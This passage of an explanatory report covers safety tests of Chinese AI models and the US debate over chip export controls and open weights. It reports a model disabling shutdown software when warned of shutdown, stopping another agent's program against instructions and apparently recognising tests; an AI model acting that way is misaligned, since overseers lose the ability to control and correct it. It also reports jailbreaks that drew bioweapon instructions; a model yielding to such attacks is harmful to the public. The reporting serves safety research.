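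The perfect score on direct requests seems to conflict with Reflection AI's comparison, in which the V4 models refused at most slightly more than a third of the biology requests. The two groups used different requests, and FAR.AI's were probably more openly malicious. A model can learn to refuse requests that show clear malicious intent and still answer a technical question from someone who gives no reason for asking.

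Kimi models from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, have also been jailbroken. Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, reported for the BBC in September that the security company Mindgard had jailbroken Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and obtained instructions for making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak worked, the model would discuss any topic and volunteer other harmful ideas. Moonshot began an internal review and said it welcomed outside testing. As with Amodei's test, the jailbreak doesn't show whether the instructions would have worked.

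In November, FAR.AI measured how often a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, complied with harmful requests. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% of those that included an attack. On direct requests alone, it would have looked like one of the safest models available.

Even a test that includes attacks can mislead if each attack is a single message. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report on 15 closed models, found that the models ranked differently when attackers could continue the conversation. The success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, while attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite succeeded less often. Cisco's 2025 test used HarmBench, a collection of single-message requests, so its ranking might also have changed in longer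 conversations.

Most of these tests came from American or British organisations. In October 2026 a Chinese group, Fangcun AI, published an assessment of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes the group as based in Beijing, with core members from Tsinghua University. Fangcun said it had received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

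Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, including whether it oversteps its instructions or evades human control. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

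These failures differ from R1's because nobody asked the model for anything harmful. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

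## The disputes over chip exports and open weights

Weak safeguards matter more in a model among the most capable, so the warnings about DeepSeek became part of an older argument over whether the United States could keep Chinese developers behind. Many people took R1 as a sign that it could not. About a week after the release, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made export controls more important.

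### Amodei's argument about costs

Training a model with more computing power improves it fairly predictably. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware also keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level, he guesses by a factor of about four a year. Companies put the savings into better models, so their spending goes up.

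Amodei placed V3 on this curve. He considered V3 DeepSeek's real innovation, because turning it into R1 took a kind of training so new that anyone could still make large gains with little money. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's" nine to twelve months before the essay. The usual fall in costs over that time would have made an equally good model three to four times cheaper. Amodei judged V3 to be worse by a factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal progress.

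If "a few $10M's" means $20–50 million, V3's reported $5.6 million was about four to nine times lower, which fits Amodei's argument. But the annual fall in costs and the factor of two are his estimates. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the trend would imply a cost only three to four times lower, and DeepSeek may have been well ahead of the trend.

Amodei had a stronger case when he objected to comparing the cost of V3's final training run with the billions that American companies spend, because those billions also cover research, failed attempts and the chips themselves. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American AI companies had no more than two or three times as many.

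He argued that export controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but hiding $100 billion is much harder. If China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time.

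Amodei expected the export controls to matter at a scale far above that of a company with 50,000 chips, so R1 doesn't prove that they failed, as some claimed, or that they work.

### How DeepSeek could have obtained its chips

Amodei saw the kinds of chips DeepSeek had as one sign that export controls were working. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that DeepSeek had a mix of three chip models from Nvidia's Hopper generation, but DeepSeek had not confirmed this.

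| Chip | Main difference | US rules when R1 came out | Possible route to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | The standard version | No sales to China since its release | Smuggling, or a shell company in another country |
| H800 | Slower links between chips | No sales to China since October 2023 | Ordinary purchase before that date |
| H20 | Much less computing power, but fast memory | Sales allowed | Ordinary purchase |

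The first rules, from October 2022, restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange between chips. This flaw let Nvidia keep selling by making the H800, which exchanges data more slowly. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed quite early that developers could train models in ways that got around the slower links. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US officials reached a similar view. They said the original rules had let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best ones.

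The October 2023 update closed this gap. In *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), Rhodium Group interpreted it as a message to chipmakers not to bother designing for the Chinese market. Nvidia still designed the H20 for China, a chip that is poor for training but good for inference (running a finished model). Amodei thought DeepSeek could not have used the H20 to train V3 but might have used it for part of the work on R1, since reasoning models generate a lot of text during training.

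About 10,000 of DeepSeek's chips were reportedly H100s, which suggests smuggling. Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances complied fully with the controls. Both claims could be true, because DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s. If so, DeepSeek built the model that alarmed Washington with chips that Nvidia had probably sold legally after the first version of the rules and before the second. That is better evidence that the rule was badly drawn than that export controls can't work in general.

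### Why Amodei wanted a lead

Amodei's case was partly about safety. He told ChinaTalk that American companies can slow down together because one law binds them all, but no authority can make the United States and China slow down together. He agreed with opponents of AI legislation that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down.

Amodei proposed that the United States build a lead over China. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. It could get that lead by accelerating, which leaves less time for caution, or by holding China back. Amodei preferred to hold China back where possible, though he said the plan "may be futile".

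Export rules don't require companies to spend the extra time on safety, so the plan also needs the domestic laws that Amodei hoped a lead would make possible. Theft could also eliminate that lead. A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that China and several other countries could steal the first extremely capable models almost immediately. The commenter acknowledged that these countries might not have enough chips to run the models competitively, in which case export controls would still matter after a theft.

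### The case against the controls

Critics of the export controls argue that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers to become more efficient, and V3's engineering fits this account. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause, because DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. But his colleague Clark told Congress that September that DeepSeek's founder had admitted to a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. If DeepSeek was that short of chips, the shortage probably affected how it designed its models. Clark's evidence is unclear, however. Elsewhere in the same document, he said the founder meant that Chinese labs need up to four times as much computing power to get the same result, which would make them less efficient than American labs.

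Nvidia objects that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei, its main Chinese rival. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but thought the most important years would be 2026 to 2030 at the latest.

Chinese chipmakers did grow quickly. Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that revenue at one chipmaker, Cambricon, rose 4,348% year on year to 2.88 billion yuan ($407 million) in the first half of 2025. The percentage is so large because Cambricon started from only about 65 million yuan. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market by August 2026. Strong domestic sales don't mean these chips are as good as Nvidia's, however. Clark cited press reports that DeepSeek had delayed a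 model after failing to train it on Huawei chips.

Chips are being smuggled, but the known cases are small by Amodei's standard. Clark mentioned a $390 million scheme in Singapore to supply DeepSeek with servers. Amodei's essay implies a price of about $20,000 a chip, so that sum would buy roughly 20,000 chips, or 2% of a million.

Anthropic also benefits from rules that keep chips from a competitor, and the essay depends on figures that only Anthropic has, such as what Sonnet cost. Nvidia has at least as much at stake on the other side. SiliconANGLE (2025) put Nvidia's sales in China at $17 billion for the financial year ending January 2025.

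### Estimates of the gap

If the controls work as Amodei hoped, Chinese models should stay well behind American ones. He wrote in his essay that V3 came close to American models that were 7–10 months older. Clark wrote that R1 had "temporarily" cut the American lead from 18 months to 6.

The most detailed estimate comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 Pro's estimated score was 800, close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. The strongest American model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, which means its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

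On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains the difference. V4 Pro scored 96–97% on three mathematics competitions, where GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so these tests barely distinguish the models. On PortBench, which tests rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it keeps PortBench private, so V4 Pro's developers could not have trained on it. Both facts make an eight-month gap more believable than a two-month one, though outsiders can't repeat the PortBench test.

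Two later estimates concern GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found it similar overall to an American model from six months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covered only hacking skills.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Months behind | How the gap was counted |
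|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | V3 | 7–10 | From training dates |
| Clark, September 2025 | R1 | 6, down from 18 | Anthropic's tests, method not given |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | About 8 | From release dates, across five fields |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | From release dates, across several fields |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4–7 | From release dates, hacking skills only |

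These numbers don't form a trend. If an American company holds a finished model for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company releases its own at once, the gap is three months shorter by release date than by training date. Models' hacking skills can also improve faster or slower than their mathematical skills. Only UK AISI compared its result with its own earlier ones, and it found the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025.

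The numbers also don't measure the effect of the controls. A steady gap of about eight months could mean that the controls are holding China back, or that they make little difference and both countries are improving at the same speed. Money, talent, and chips bought before the bans also affect the gap, and nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted access to Nvidia's products.

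The estimates create a problem for Amodei's safety plan, which assumed a two-year lead. Six months of extra safety work would use up most or all of the lead that CAISI measured.

### How the export rules changed

Amodei wanted the United States to ban the H20 too, and in April 2025 it effectively did. The Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, a requirement Nvidia expected to cost it $5.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. In July the Trump administration reversed course as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue from the sales. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that the deal was a one-off. Clark objected to the sales themselves, citing an estimate that the H20 was 20% faster than the banned H100 at running finished models.

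Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put this into effect in January. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. An independent American laboratory must check the chips, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number the manufacturer has shipped to American users, which could still be a very large number for a popular chip.

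Few H200s reached China. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also restricting the chips. According to James, Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By 18 November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

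Amodei had written that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips. In 2026, Beijing's own import policy also helped keep chips out of China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In early 2025 Amodei was less worried about this than about chip sales, because the United States can cut off rented access at once, but he said that large-scale renting, at least, would eventually have to stop. BIS (2026) announced a rule against remote access in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,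 Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance. An H200 chip has about 15,800, so roughly 760 chips reach the threshold. The 2,000 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would have been well over it. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so it is too early to judge the effect.

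### Whether open weights make weak safeguards more dangerous

Chip controls affect who can build a strong model, but they do much less to limit the use of a model whose developer has already published the weights, as DeepSeek had with R1.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that, for business, whether weights are available is "mostly" a red herring, because Anthropic's customers cared about how good a model was and someone still has to pay for the computers that run an open one. On security, he said a model's power matters most. He didn't want China to get a very powerful model through theft or publication, but he wasn't concerned about a weak one. That worry is about American models reaching China and doesn't address what other people might do with a Chinese model.

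UK AISI sees a larger difference in what developers can do after release. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair broken safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options. DeepSeek can release a safer version, but it can't change or recall the copies that people already have.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A more powerful model lets someone do more harm, and releasing it openly leaves the developer less able to respond afterwards. R1 knew too little about biology for its openness to matter much there, but losing control of a model that could help someone cause serious harm would matter a great deal.

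Weak safeguards may make less difference to an open model than to a closed one. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models, but noted that people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards. Better safeguards in R1 would have stopped casual users and protected businesses that built products on it, but done little to stop someone able to retrain it. In 2025 FAR.AI found that further training can strip the safeguards from closed models too, though their developers can at least restrict who trains them and how.

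People can use an open model while keeping their data to themselves, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change without warning. Researchers can also study it directly, as UK AISI does for some of its own safety research. Open models are often cheap too, which helps attackers as well as everyone else. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $1.19 to run with V4 Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus got further.

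The chip shortage may give Chinese companies another reason to publish weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) pointed out that releasing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines. If a shortage of chips encourages Chinese developers to publish, export controls meant to slow them could also help spread their models.

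UK AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can get the same hacking skills without safeguards. The 4–7 month gap it measured may not apply to the newest skills, because two American models made unusually large advances in April 2026. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test in July 2026, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

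US export policy has moved away from controlling weights. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 created an export-control category for the weights of certain advanced models. The category excluded weights already public and could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its own model. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule on remote access formally removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster.

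That leaves much of the decision with developers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with advanced hacking skills, for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Anyone could then download the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep their most capable hacking models closed and require organisations to register before using them.
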